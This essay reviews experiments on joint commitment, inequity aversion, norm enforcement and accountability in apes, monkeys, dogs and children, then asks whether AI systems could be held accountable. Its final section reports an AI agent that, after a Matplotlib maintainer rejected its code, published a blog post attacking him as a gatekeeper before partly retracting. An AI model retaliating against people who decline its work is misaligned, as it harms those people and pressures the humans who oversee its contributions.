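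Apes might also fail to form joint commitments because they do not notice that both partners know about the invitation. Tomasello cites an experiment in which he and a colleague had a human look at the subject just as the two began watching a video together. Children afterwards stayed closer to a person who had given them this look than to one who had not, but the look made no difference to chimpanzees. An invitation would hardly amount to an agreement if the ape did not see that both partners knew about it.

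Three-year-olds should take the same test without words, because in most experiments on their commitments an adult proposed the game aloud and the child said "Okay". If the children kept to the wordless agreement and the apes did not, lack of speech could not explain the apes' failure. If the children failed too, the test would be too weak for us to learn anything about apes from it. If the apes passed, Tomasello would have to accept that joint commitments either arose before the human and chimpanzee lines separated or evolved more than once.

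## Whether animals have a sense of fairness

Partners who have kept their agreement still have to divide what they got. Tomasello argues that early human hunters came to see each other as equally deserving of the meat, which no other ape does. Frans de Waal and the psychologist Sarah Brosnan suspected that the sense of fairness has much older roots, because many animals cooperate and an animal loses out if its partners keep taking more than their share. Most researchers have tested this by looking for inequity aversion, in which an animal rejects an outcome because another individual gets more or less than it does.

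### Cucumber and grapes

Brosnan and de Waal described the best-known of these experiments in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). Two female capuchin monkeys sat side by side. An experimenter gave one of them a token, rewarded her with food when she handed it back, and then did the same with the other. Capuchins will work for cucumber but much prefer grapes. Duncan (2003) reports in *Yerkes study* that when both monkeys got cucumber, the one under study completed 95% of her exchanges. When her partner got a grape for the same work, she completed only 60%. In the remaining exchanges she failed to return the token or turned down the cucumber, and some monkeys threw it at the experimenter. When the partner got a grape for doing nothing, the rate fell to 20%.

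These refusals may have been reactions to the sight of grapes rather than protests against unequal rewards. In another condition the monkey had no partner, and the experimenter put the grapes in the empty space next to her. She completed 55% of her exchanges, slightly fewer than when another monkey got the grapes for the same work. Fletcher (2008), in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, recounts the psychologist Clive Wynne's objection that there is no inequity if nobody gets anything better, so the presence of a grape seemed enough to put the monkeys off cucumber.

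Brosnan and de Waal replied in 2004 that, as the test went on, the monkeys refused more often when a partner got the grapes and less often when the grapes were only on view. One would expect this if the monkeys got used to seeing grapes but not to seeing another monkey get them. However, the original paper had reported no significant difference between the two conditions, and the trend came from a later reanalysis of data on just five monkeys.

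The anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that a monkey that refuses cucumber makes the inequality worse, since her partner keeps the grape. This suggests that the monkeys were not trying to reduce the inequality, but they may still have minded it. In an impunity game, one player divides a sum of money and the other can only take the offered share or go without. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, note that people, like the monkeys, often refuse unfair shares even though the other player keeps his money.

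### Disappointment without comparison

A capuchin might refuse cucumber because she was hoping for a grape, whether or not another monkey got one. To separate this disappointment from inequity aversion, researchers compare trials in which a partner gets the better food with trials in which the animal sees the better food but no partner gets it. The experimenter may put it in an empty cage, or show it to both animals and then give both of them the worse food. An animal that compares itself with its partner should refuse more often when the partner gets the better food. *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* (Heaney, Gray and Taylor, 2017) reports that crows and ravens did the opposite, exchanging less when they saw the better food and had no partner than when a partner got it.

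An animal may also be disappointed in the person who hands out the food. In 2017 Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this with nine chimpanzees, who always got the worse food. The better food went either to a partner or to an empty room, and either a person or a machine handed it out. The chimpanzees refused their food more often when a person handed it out, whether or not they had a partner. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees were reacting to someone who could have treated them better.

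Oberliessen and Kalenscher reply that these chimpanzees may still have felt unfairly treated but held the person responsible instead of the other chimpanzee. This stretches the idea of inequity, because the chimpanzees objected even when nobody else got anything. But they are right that an animal can have expectations about how others should treat it without comparing itself with anyone.

### Sixty thousand trials

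Most of these experiments tested only a few animals, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the original data in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*. They requested data from 30 studies and obtained 23 datasets, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal did a task, usually handing back a token, and could accept or reject the reward. Their statistical model allowed refusal rates and reactions to each condition to vary by species, study and individual animal.

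They tested three predictions. The table gives the odds of refusal (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting) relative to the comparison condition, so 1 means no difference.

| Prediction | Relative odds, all species (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Animals refuse more when a partner gets better food, or the same food for less work | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | Not significant (p = 0.09) |
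| Animals refuse more when better food is on show, whoever gets it | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | Significant (p = 0.03) |
| When better food is on show, animals refuse more if a partner gets it | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | No effect (p = 0.99) |

The last row matters most because it isolates what the partner's good fortune adds to the sight of the food, and it added nothing. Ritov and colleagues also found no significant effect of inequity when they analysed chimpanzees or capuchins alone. They had registered only the first test in advance. One of them, Engelmann, had proposed that chimpanzees are disappointed in the person, but the team gave the original data a fair test by including every species, then only those in which someone had reported inequity aversion.

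Their results are strong evidence against a large, general effect, but weaker evidence against a small effect in one species. The capuchin comparison in the last row used three studies and 30 monkeys. The best estimate was 1.39, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.29, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a sizeable one. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* points out that capuchin results also seem to vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or the housing.

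Ritov and colleagues left out tasks in which animals choose between an equal and an unequal division, tasks in which they work together, and tests of whole groups. They also left out all studies of dogs, which mostly measure how long a dog keeps obeying. They could not obtain seven other data sets, but only one of those studies had reported inequity aversion.

### Brosnan's defence and later evidence

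The year before the meta-analysis appeared, Brosnan (2023) argued in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* that such experiments probably underestimate what animals notice. The experiments measure whether an animal will give up food, and a monkey that sees its partner getting a better reward may still want its cucumber. Animals on restricted diets refuse less often than well-fed ones. Children often accept the worse reward but complain about it, while dogs accept it and afterwards spend less time with the experimenter and the other dog.

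Ritov and colleagues answer that hunger and attractive food should also make animals less likely to refuse out of disappointment, yet their analysis found an effect of disappointment. So these factors can't easily explain why it found no effect of inequity. Still, the analysis concerns refusals, and Brosnan may be right that some animals notice an inequity and put up with it.

Brosnan argues that inequity aversion helps animals recognise bad partners, so it should appear in species that regularly cooperate with non-relatives. On her reading of the evidence, capuchins, chimpanzees and some macaques show it, while gorillas and orang-utans, which cooperate less, do not. Ritov and colleagues note that the species reported to show inequity aversion are all cooperative, but they found no effect even in those species.

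Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) have since reported evidence on the other side in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. They had six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo exchange plastic tubes for food and combined the results with older data on bonobos. The odds of completing an exchange were 3.25 times as high when the partner got the same food as when it got better food. Both foods stayed in view throughout, so seeing the better food could not by itself explain the difference.

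Radovanović and colleagues then repeated Engelmann's experiment with the person and the machine. The bonobos refused most often when the machine gave a partner the better food, which fits inequity aversion rather than disappointment in a person. But only three bonobos worked with the machine, and those who dealt with a person did not refuse more when they had a partner, although the bonobos in the first experiment had reacted to unequal food from a person. The researchers have no plausible explanation for this discrepancy and call for more research.

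Dogs provide better evidence that an animal's reaction can depend on what happens to its partner. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reviews experiments in which two dogs from one household took turns giving a paw to a person. A dog that got bread kept going even when its partner got sausage. But a dog that got nothing stopped sooner when its partner got bread than when it had no partner. It also licked its lips, yawned and scratched more, all signs of stress. When there was no partner, the experimenters still moved a piece of bread to the empty place to make the conditions comparable.

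Two later experiments confirmed the result, and one also found it in wolves, so it probably isn't a product of domestication. The dogs seem to care when only the other dog gets food, but not about the quality of the food. Watching another dog eat may also be more frustrating than watching bread move about, in which case their reaction would again be disappointment rather than a sense of fairness.

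Fletcher used a test that didn't depend on refusals. She let seven male capuchins choose between two drawers. Both gave the chooser one piece of food, but one gave a partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. The capuchins chose the equal drawer more often when they had a partner, and chose at random when they had none. Disappointment can't explain this, since the chooser's own reward never changed. But the chooser gave up nothing by picking the equal drawer, and a male might dislike seeing a rival do well. An animal can also mind when another has more and still want much more for itself.

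A sense of fairness should make an animal mind getting more than its partner, as well as getting less. Brosnan and de Waal (2014), in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness*, accept that a complete sense of fairness includes this. Brosnan cites one experiment in which chimpanzees refused the better food more often when their partner got worse food than when both got the better food, and says nobody has found this in any other non-human species. Ritov and colleagues' meta-analysis did not test for it, because they used only trials in which the animal under study got the worse food.

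### Sharing after joint work

In most of these experiments, a person or a machine decides who gets what, and the monkey that gets the grape has done nothing to its neighbour. Tomasello's claim is about partners who have produced something together and must divide it themselves.

If two chimpanzees pull in a board with food piled in the middle, the dominant one typically takes it all, and over repeated trials the two stop working together. Tomasello reports that pairs of three-year-olds divide the food more or less equally and can keep working together indefinitely. Three-year-olds share less when they have not worked with anyone. Across cultures, they then give away about one item in four when they can share as they like.

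Hamann and colleagues tested in 2011 whether working together leads to more equal sharing. Pairs of three-year-olds pulled in rewards together, and one child ended up with more, apparently by luck. The unlucky child often remarked on it, saying, for instance, "I only have one". About three-quarters of the time, the lucky child handed over enough to make the shares equal. Children who had not worked together almost never did this. In a similar experiment, chimpanzees let a partner take some of the food equally often whether or not the two had worked for it together.

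A later experiment by Corbit and colleagues supports Tomasello's argument that sympathy for a partner cannot explain such equal sharing. Children who had worked together readily accepted only equal divisions. They objected even to getting more than their partner, which children who had not worked together did not do. In another pair of studies, children shared sweets more often with a partner who had helped to pull the sweets in than with a child who was merely nearby, while chimpanzees rarely shared in either situation.

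These comparisons support Tomasello's view better than the refusal experiments do, because they show an effect of collaboration in children that is absent in chimpanzees. But the tasks differed slightly, since letting a partner take food is more passive than handing it over. A chimpanzee that thought its partner deserved half might still find it hard to give up food within its reach.

Studies of capuchins also make the question harder to answer. Brosnan reports that they share more food with a partner when they needed the partner's help to get it than when they could get it alone. Partners who receive none of the food help less in later trials. In another experiment, two capuchins had to pull in a tray together, and sometimes one side held better food. Pairs in which the dominant monkey always took the better side often failed to cooperate, even when both sides held the same food. Pairs that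 took turns cooperated much more successfully, and their dominant monkeys also did better.

So capuchins apparently share more after joint work, which Tomasello says chimpanzees do not do. However, a monkey that shares with its helper may only have learnt that a helper who gets nothing stops helping, and a monkey that stops helping may only have learnt that it gets nothing for its help. In the children's experiment, the lucky child evened out the shares even though nobody had threatened to leave.

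### Turning down an unfair offer

Economists study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, so she punishes the proposer by giving up her own share. Most people reject offers they consider unfair. In a simplified version of this game, five-year-olds gave up rewards to punish a partner who had not shared equally. Chimpanzees did not do so in an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in 2007. Oberliessen and Kalenscher also list a later study by Kaiser and colleagues that found no inequity aversion in chimpanzees.

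In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues, including Brosnan and de Waal, reported a conflicting result. A chimpanzee chose between a token worth an equal split and one worth more to itself. Choosers mostly picked the equal split when a partner had to help exchange the token, but preferred the selfish token when the partner had no role. They behaved somewhat like people who fear rejection, although no partner ever refused a selfish offer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how chimpanzees choose when they need help than of whether they resent an unfair share.

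Chimpanzees do punish others for some things. In another experiment by Jensen and colleagues, they retaliated more often when a partner stole their food than when the experimenter moved it to the partner, although they lost the food either way. They seem to mind what the thief did, or at least to blame whoever visibly took the food, whereas an unequal offer takes away nothing they already had.

### Fair procedures and different cultures

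People will often accept less than others if they think the procedure was fair. In a study by Grocke and colleagues, five-year-olds disliked getting a smaller share unless the group had agreed beforehand on a fair method, such as rolling a die. In a later study, children were also content to get less if they had had a say in the decision. A dislike of inequality doesn't easily explain these results, since the shares were just as unequal when the children were content. Tomasello concludes that the children care about being treated as equals.

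Brosnan says nobody has found an effect of procedure in other primates. For example, they are no more likely to refuse a reward when their partner did less work for it. This seems to conflict with the 2003 experiment, in which the capuchins refused most often when their partners got grapes without working, though later experiments apparently did not confirm this. Unequal work is also a crude test of procedure. A closer equivalent to the die would be a visible lottery that an animal had sometimes won and sometimes lost.

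Children's sense of fairness is partly universal and partly varies by culture. Ritov and colleagues say that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four have given up rewards to avoid getting less than another child. In a 2015 study of seven cultures, Blake and colleagues found this reaction in all of them, and it grew stronger with age. Children in only three of the cultures also rejected getting more than the other child, and they did so less strongly.

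This variation matters for Tomasello's account, because a child who minds getting less may be thinking only of herself. Minding that the other child gets less is closer to what he means by fairness, and outside collaboration it is evidently not universal. He could reply that Blake's children were judging shares that an adult had set out, not rewards they had earned together. That is reasonable, but his case then depends on finding that children in many cultures even out what they have earned together, and most of his detailed evidence comes from Western children.

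Adults differ too. Brosnan and de Waal cite a comparison of ultimatum games in several societies, in which the Machiguenga of Peru made the lowest offers, averaging 26% of the total. Proposers may have offered even that much because they feared rejection.

### What fairness adds to obligation

Tomasello thinks fairness is one of the first things partners owe each other, because each sees the other as equally deserving. The child who says "I only have one" has compared the shares and apparently thinks she should have had as many as her partner. Her partner accepts the complaint by handing over the extras. Fairness thus gives partners a standard that one can appeal to and the other can judge herself by, and Tomasello thinks this is a large part of being answerable.

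Inequity aversion alone would be weak evidence of a sense of fairness. Even if future experiments showed beyond doubt that capuchins refuse cucumber because their partners get grapes, the capuchin with the cucumber might only be envious. On Darwall's account, she would have a complaint only if she took herself to have the authority to demand equal treatment and addressed the complaint to someone who could recognise that authority. The behaviour of the monkey with the grape would be more informative. If she gave up part of her grape, or refused it until her neighbour got one, she would at least be acting as if her neighbour had a claim.

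The chimpanzees who refused food from a person but not from a machine may be closer to the resentment Strawson described, which responds to how someone treats us and does not require that anyone else get something better. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that fairness grew out of expectations about how partners in a relationship should behave. If so, the refusals that count as evidence against inequity aversion in chimpanzees are also evidence of one way it could have begun.

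Radovanović and colleagues mention a simpler explanation. Chimpanzees may have learnt that people sometimes change what they offer and machines do not, so refusing is worth trying only with a person. A further experiment could give the person an excuse, for example by locking the better food in a box that he visibly tries and fails to open. If chimpanzees expect something of him, they should refuse less often than when he could give them the better food but chooses not to. Even then, they might refuse less only because they had worked out that he could not change his offer, so the experimenters would also need trials in which he could help but had not noticed the better food.

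## Whether animals follow norms and hold one another to account

A chimpanzee that refuses food from a person may expect better of him, but this does not show that it thinks he broke a rule, or that it would ever admit to breaking one itself. Darwall's condition for moral agency, second-personal competence, requires both abilities, since a competent being makes demands on others and holds itself to the demands they make on it.

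Suppose that low-ranking chimpanzees in some group never take food from high-ranking ones. This may be a mere regularity, as when all the animals in a dry region drink at the same pool because there is no other. It may be a habit that retaliation keeps in place, because chimpanzees that grabbed food got bitten. Or it may be a norm that the animals accept as legitimate, so that an offender would see the owner's anger as justified. An observer could tell which it was only when an animal broke the pattern. *The emergence of human prosociality* supports the second explanation for such rules in primates, arguing that individual learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain them and that there is no evidence of anything resembling a norm.

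### Children's protests and repairs

Normative protest is objecting that someone did what one must not do, rather than complaining that one dislikes it. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, looked for it in two- and three-year-olds. An experimenter taught each child a simple game with rules and played it with them, and then a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In the control condition the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake, so a child who merely disliked the action should have objected in both conditions. According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, three-year-olds, and to some extent two-year-olds, protested against the mistake in normative language, although it did not affect them.

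*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so experiments with games show little about how children come to understand norms. An illegal move in chess, for example, does not wrong anybody. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also warn that children's protests in these experiments can show only a limited amount. A child who tells the puppet "not like that" may only be helping it to play the game correctly.

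Objecting to a partner who fails to do her part is closer to what Darwall has in mind. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017) had 144 three-year-olds agree in pairs to play a game. The game then stopped halfway. If the partner had deliberately abandoned her part, the child got upset, protested in normative terms and later told on her. If the partner did not know how to play, the child taught her. If the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. Since the game stopped in every case, disappointment does not explain why children rebuked only the partner who had deliberately quit. Tomasello notes that children in this situation say things like "One must pull on the rope", which applies to anyone in that role.

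Young children also consider whom a rule binds. In one experiment that Tomasello cites, children protested when someone who had agreed to a norm broke it, but not when someone who had never agreed did the same. In another, preschoolers enforced a convention only on members of their own group, but objected to harm against a group member no matter who caused it.

These experiments show children making demands. There is less evidence that they accept demands, which is harder to observe. Tomasello says that a child whose partner protests typically gives way because she sees the protest as legitimate, and he also cites guilt as evidence. In an experiment by Vaish and colleagues, children who had more or less accidentally ruined a playmate's creation tried hard to repair it. Sympathy for the playmate could also prompt repairs, so the best evidence of guilt would be a child doing more to repair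 damage she caused than damage she merely saw.

Over and colleagues came close to this comparison with five-year-olds they had assigned to a group. The children felt they should make amends to the victim when a member of their group had been mean to someone, but not when an outsider had. Sympathy does not easily explain the difference, because the victim presumably needed comfort just as much in both cases. But the children had not done the harm themselves, so their amends were not a response to blame for their own conduct.

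Kachel and colleagues report that three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task longer if they had promised an adult they would do it. The adult had the same power over them either way, although the children may have expected her to be angrier if they broke a promise.

### When the victim is somebody else

A chimpanzee that attacks a thief for taking its food may be reacting only to its own loss. Some researchers therefore regard third-party punishment, in which an uninvolved individual punishes an offender, as the only adequate behavioural evidence of a norm. Riedl and colleagues (2012) let dominant chimpanzees collapse a food tray to stop a thief from eating what it had stolen. The chimpanzees did this when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's, even if the victim was a relative.

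Other evidence gives more support to the idea that chimpanzees hold one another to account. A subordinate that loses food to a thief screams, and the group may then chase or threaten the thief. In an experiment by Mendes and colleagues, chimpanzees watched one human give food to somebody and another tease somebody by holding it back. When a third human later attacked either the giver or the teaser, the chimpanzees were more willing to open a door to keep watching if the victim was the teaser. They apparently liked seeing him suffer, but wanting someone to suffer is not the same as demanding that he behave better, and watching him makes no demand of him.

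Female vervet monkeys attack males that stay out of fights with neighbouring groups, and groom males that join in. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) identify cleaner fish as the clearest case of third-party punishment outside humans. Cleaners eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus, and when a female bites some off, her male partner chases her away. But the punisher has a stake in both cases. The vervets' fights affect the whole group, and since clients punish cleaners that cheat, the male may be protecting his own meals.

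Third-party punishment is a doubtful test of moral agency. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites experiments in which children give something up to punish people who break norms, but only from the age of six, although they protest at three. But in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-olds a screen on which looking at a figure made a stone crush it. Across five experiments with 120 infants, the infants used their gaze against figures that had behaved antisocially. If this is punishment, infants can punish others years before anyone would hold them responsible for their own actions.

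If chimpanzees condemn any kind of conduct, it is probably attacks on infants. Observers have reported bystanders protesting at such attacks and intervening in them. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) found that captive chimpanzees looked longer at film of chimpanzees killing an infant than at film of violence between adults or a monkey hunt. They may have looked longer because the scene was unusual or alarming. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, point out that we cannot tell from looking times how a chimpanzee would treat the attacker.

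Adult chimpanzees also let infants do things they would not tolerate from juveniles. This resembles the exemption that Strawson thought people give to young children, but adults may put up with infants because infants are harmless. It would be stronger evidence if they were also lenient with a grown newcomer that did not yet know the group's ways, and stricter once it had time to learn them.

### Going along with the group

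Following a norm can mean giving up something one prefers. In an experiment by Haun and Tomasello (2014), children who had found their own solution to a problem switched to a different one that a group was using, while chimpanzees kept to what they had learnt. Tomasello infers that apes learn from one another but show nothing like normative conformity.

Some other results seem to conflict with this. Hopper and colleagues taught the top-ranking female of a chimpanzee group to exchange one kind of token for a piece of carrot. Most of the others discovered that a different token would get them a grape, which they preferred, but they kept choosing the carrot token. In the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire, females that move to a new group take up its tools even when their old ones worked better. In another experiment, researchers gave groups of vervet monkeys pink and blue corn and at first made one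 colour taste bad. Each group kept avoiding that colour after the bad taste was gone, and monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference tended to adopt it.

Animals can copy others to get information, without feeling pressure to conform. A newly arrived vervet can reasonably assume that the residents know which corn is bad, particularly as one colour really had been. Information explains the chimpanzees' choice of carrots less well, because they had learned for themselves that the other token was worth more. They may have been wary of departing from the top-ranking female's choice. Westra and colleagues suggest letting each animal choose either in private or in front of the group. If the chimpanzees took the grapes only in private, social pressure was keeping them to the carrots.

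There is also slight evidence that conforming brings social benefits. Two female chimpanzees joined a zoo group whose females had an unusual way of walking with their arms crossed. One of the newcomers soon took it up, and two years later she seemed better integrated than the other. The group may have rewarded her for walking as they did, but with only two animals it is just as likely that she was more sociable, and so both copied more and made more friends.

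### Looking for norms without looking for thoughts

Psychologists disagree about what mental abilities people need to follow a norm. Some think it requires a sense of "we", others that it requires beliefs about what other people believe, and others that ordinary learning from reward and punishment is enough. So there is no agreed mental ability to look for in animals. Westra and colleagues propose looking for a pattern of behaviour first and asking about its psychology later. They take the idea from research on animal culture, which had stalled over whether animals can imitate and teach, but progressed rapidly once researchers concentrated on finding traditions.

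They look for a normative regularity, meaning behaviour that members of a community share and that social pressure keeps in place. Other members give an individual a reason to conform through reactions such as attacking it, avoiding it, refusing to cooperate with it, or grooming it more often. Drinking at the only pool would not count, because thirst explains it.

The two main kinds of evidence for norms in animals would be bystanders treating conformers better than nonconformers, and individuals conforming more when others can see them. Westra and colleagues also describe more demanding kinds of norm. Some sets of normative regularities distinguish one community from another of the same species, as human customs do. Others govern enforcement itself, such as the human expectation that parents may punish their child but strangers may not. Finding these in monkeys would require observing whether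 those that fail to punish offenders become outcasts too. Westra and colleagues claim only that nobody has looked for norms properly, not that any species has them.

The definition is very broad. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat any cricket that falls out of line, so their marching counts as a normative regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection, but Andrews and colleagues accept the result. They grade norms along six dimensions: how individuals represent the rule, understand one another's behaviour, think of themselves as acting together, punish and teach, and what motivates them. The crickets would score very low, and three-year-old children much higher.

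The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a similar view. In her account, which Monsó and Moore (2023) summarise in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, people comply with what others approve of, enforce what they approve of, and comment on both in normative language. Heyes replies in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that compliance and enforcement are enough for an implicit form of normativity. If newcomers to a vervet group adopted the local colour of corn because residents rewarded them for eating it or punished them for eating the other, that would be a norm, even if the residents did not know they were enforcing anything.

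These frameworks help to distinguish a regularity from a habit that others enforce, a distinction researchers have rarely tried to draw in the wild. They are less useful for distinguishing an enforced habit from a norm that offenders accept. If an animal conforms only when others are watching, Westra and colleagues would rightly conclude that social pressure maintains the pattern. On Darwall's account, however, the animal is probably just afraid, like the macaques that held back until the dominant male was out of sight.

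The highest level of motivation that Andrews and colleagues describe is closer to Darwall's concern. At this level, an individual conforms at some cost, without an audience or any expectation of reward. But they add that simple reinforcement learning could produce such behaviour. A well-trained dog may stay off the sofa in an empty house without supposing that its owner had any right to forbid it.

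### Infants and three-year-olds

If second-personal competence is what apes lack, it matters when humans acquire it. Tomasello argues that children become second-personal agents only at about three, by taking part in joint activities. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, think this is far too late. Infants of two or three months already smile and coo at people, expect an answer, and get upset if someone who has been responding to them suddenly keeps a still face. By nine to twelve months they look at things together with someone else and exchange a knowing glance about them. Moll and colleagues add that Tomasello himself describes partners in joint attention as relating "second-personally".

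They concede, however, that infants may not make or acknowledge claims on other people's conduct, and so may not meet Darwall's criteria. An infant who cries at a still face wants a response, but nothing suggests that she thinks anyone owes her one. The concession resolves much of the dispute, because "second-personal" covers both addressing someone and holding him to account, and only holding others to account makes someone a moral agent.

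Their evidence still poses a problem for Tomasello's claim that collaboration creates second-personal agents. If infants treat others as a "you" long before they can make an agreement, part of that ability comes from being cared for, as Carpendale and Lewis argue. The process also continues past age three. Moll and colleagues note that in Tomasello's 2019 book, *Becoming Human*, children become "responsible" agents who can give reasons, and whom others can hold accountable, only at six or seven.

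Moll and colleagues also doubt that three-year-olds protest on behalf of a group. If a mother shows her daughter how to prepare a potato, the girl takes it to be the right way to prepare potatoes, not her people's way. She may not even know that other peoples exist. This view would explain a child's "one must" as easily as Tomasello's account does, but it would leave out the "we" that he thinks makes the rule legitimate. The finding that preschoolers enforced conventions only on their own group supports Tomasello. Moll and colleagues could answer that experimenters had told these children exactly who belonged, whereas children often cannot see the boundaries of real groups.

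### Accepting a reproach

An animal that merely submits is responding to the strength of whoever is angry with it, so it should give in to a stronger opponent whether or not it has done anything wrong, ignore a weaker one, and resume its earlier behavior once the danger has passed. An animal that accepts a reproach is responding to what it did, so it should take notice even when the victim is too weak to hurt it, distinguish justified complaints from unjustified ones, and make amends to the victim rather than appease the strongest animal nearby.

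Some apes that learnt to communicate with symbols have used the symbol for "bad" to describe their own misbehaviour. This is the most suggestive evidence so far, but people presumably taught them the symbol when they misbehaved, so the apes may only have been naming a kind of act. Behdadi argues that dogs and their owners take part in shared practices of responsibility, because dogs respond to praise and anger, but thinks animals are more often fit to make a complaint than to answer one from a human adult. Pet dogs are also poor subjects for this question, because their owners control their food and freedom, and any sign of contrition may be submission.

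Chimpanzees could provide a fairer test. A high-ranking chimpanzee could take food that a low-ranking one was holding, with no other chimpanzee close enough to hear and help the victim. The thief would then hear the victim's scream and could pull a rope to give the victim replacement food. In one comparison, a machine would remove the food instead. In another, the high-ranking chimpanzee would take food that had always been its own. The researchers would play the same recorded scream each time, so the noise could not explain any difference.

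A chimpanzee that feared only retaliation would have no reason to pull the rope in any of these situations. If it felt sorry for the other, or wanted the screaming to stop, it should pull equally often in all of them. If it accepted the complaint, it should pull mainly after it had taken what the other was holding. The chimpanzee would have to lose nothing by pulling, because chimpanzees find it hard to part with food even when they are not in conflict with a partner.

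A chimpanzee might still have learnt in its own group that thefts lead to trouble but other losses do not. Researchers could reduce this worry by using an offence it had never committed, such as failing to pull its end of a new apparatus while a partner pulled the other. They should also run the test with three-year-olds, whose spoken apologies are weak evidence of acceptance because adults teach children to say sorry, and an apology on command is no better evidence than a dog's lowered head.

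## Whether an artificial system could be held accountable

Researchers struggle to tell whether an ape has accepted a reproach, partly because apes cannot talk. Artificial systems can talk, but they produce complaints and apologies so fluently that the words prove little.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular programming library. Such an agent combines a language model, a program that has learnt from huge amounts of text how to continue a text, with software that lets it keep notes, use websites and carry out tasks. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the code. He had set the task aside for novice programmers to learn on, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

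The agent then attacked Shambaugh in a blog post. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". In PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh says the agent used the language of oppression. In a second post, which the unsigned website CoClaw quotes, the agent took some of this back, writing "I crossed a line in my response". If a person had written the two posts, most readers would conclude that the writer could make a demand and accept a complaint.

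### Four conditions and no mention of biology

To be held accountable on Darwall's account, an artificial system would have to recognise a demand as legitimate, hold itself to that demand, answer for failing to meet it, and have the standing to make demands in return. None of these conditions refers to a brain, a body or an evolutionary history, so being a machine does not by itself rule out accountability. An AI agent that handles a shop's refunds and tells a customer her money will arrive by Friday would be accountable to her for that promise only if it met all four conditions.

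If an artificial agent promises a customer a refund and the money doesn't arrive, the agent has to recognize that she is entitled to complain. It has to treat her demand as a reason to pay because she is the one it promised the money to. Doing what she asks is not enough, because a system that did whatever anyone asked would also send her refund to a stranger who claimed it. Checking her name against a list and paying is not enough either, because the agent would then resemble Darwall's man who carefully avoids treading on people's feet but thinks he answers to nobody.

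Next, the agent has to hold itself to the promise when nobody reminds it and when another goal, such as keeping refunds low, conflicts with it. This takes time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that a language model that runs for a few minutes could be a person, because the abilities that make someone a person show over a life. They consider only models embedded in software that supplies memory, lasting commitments and stable dispositions, and they think even today's agents fall short.

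Memory alone would not make an artificial system accountable. Shambaugh reports that OpenClaw, the software behind the Matplotlib agent, keeps the agent's personality in a "soul" file, which begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Both the owner and the agent can rewrite this file. A promise means little if the agent can delete both the promise and the character that made it. Preventing anyone from editing the file would not solve the problem either, since the agent would then keep its promise only because it could not change the file.

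Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says that an agent is accountable to a forum, roughly the people it answers to, if they can ask what it did, discuss this with it and sanction it. He thinks that too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, which is agents that give accounts of what they did, demand accounts from people and other agents, and use the process to work better. Sanction is the hardest condition to meet. If a shop is fined for its agent's late refund, the shop loses something, but it is unclear whether the agent does.

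The last condition, standing, would follow from the others if Darwall is right that anyone with second-personal competence has the authority to hold others to their obligations. A machine that could be held accountable would therefore also have the authority to hold people accountable. That authority might not extend to complaints about wrongs done to the machine itself. An artificial agent that saw a warehouse worker cheating a customer could blame him as any member of the moral community could, even if the agent itself could not be cheated.

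Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a machine could have claims of its own. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that people count as full members of society because they have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning an idea of a worthwhile life that they can pursue and revise. The conception of the good matters most for standing. If a being had no ends of its own, there would be nothing for others to obstruct, so nobody would need to justify anything to it.

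Neither ability requires feeling, they argue. One might object that a sense of justice includes a desire to be just, and that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at it. But on another theory, desiring something means being disposed to bring it about, and a machine could have that disposition. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens could share whatever their views about the mind, so he could not assume the first theory. His definition therefore has room for artificial persons. A critic can reply that Rawls was thinking only of human beings, so the fact that the definition doesn't mention feeling doesn't settle whether persons need it.

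The Matplotlib agent is a poor candidate in any case. Its complaint presupposed that Shambaugh had thwarted its own project, but its owner had assigned that project. In Shambaugh's follow-up post, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, the owner describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software.

### What companies have and a language model may lack

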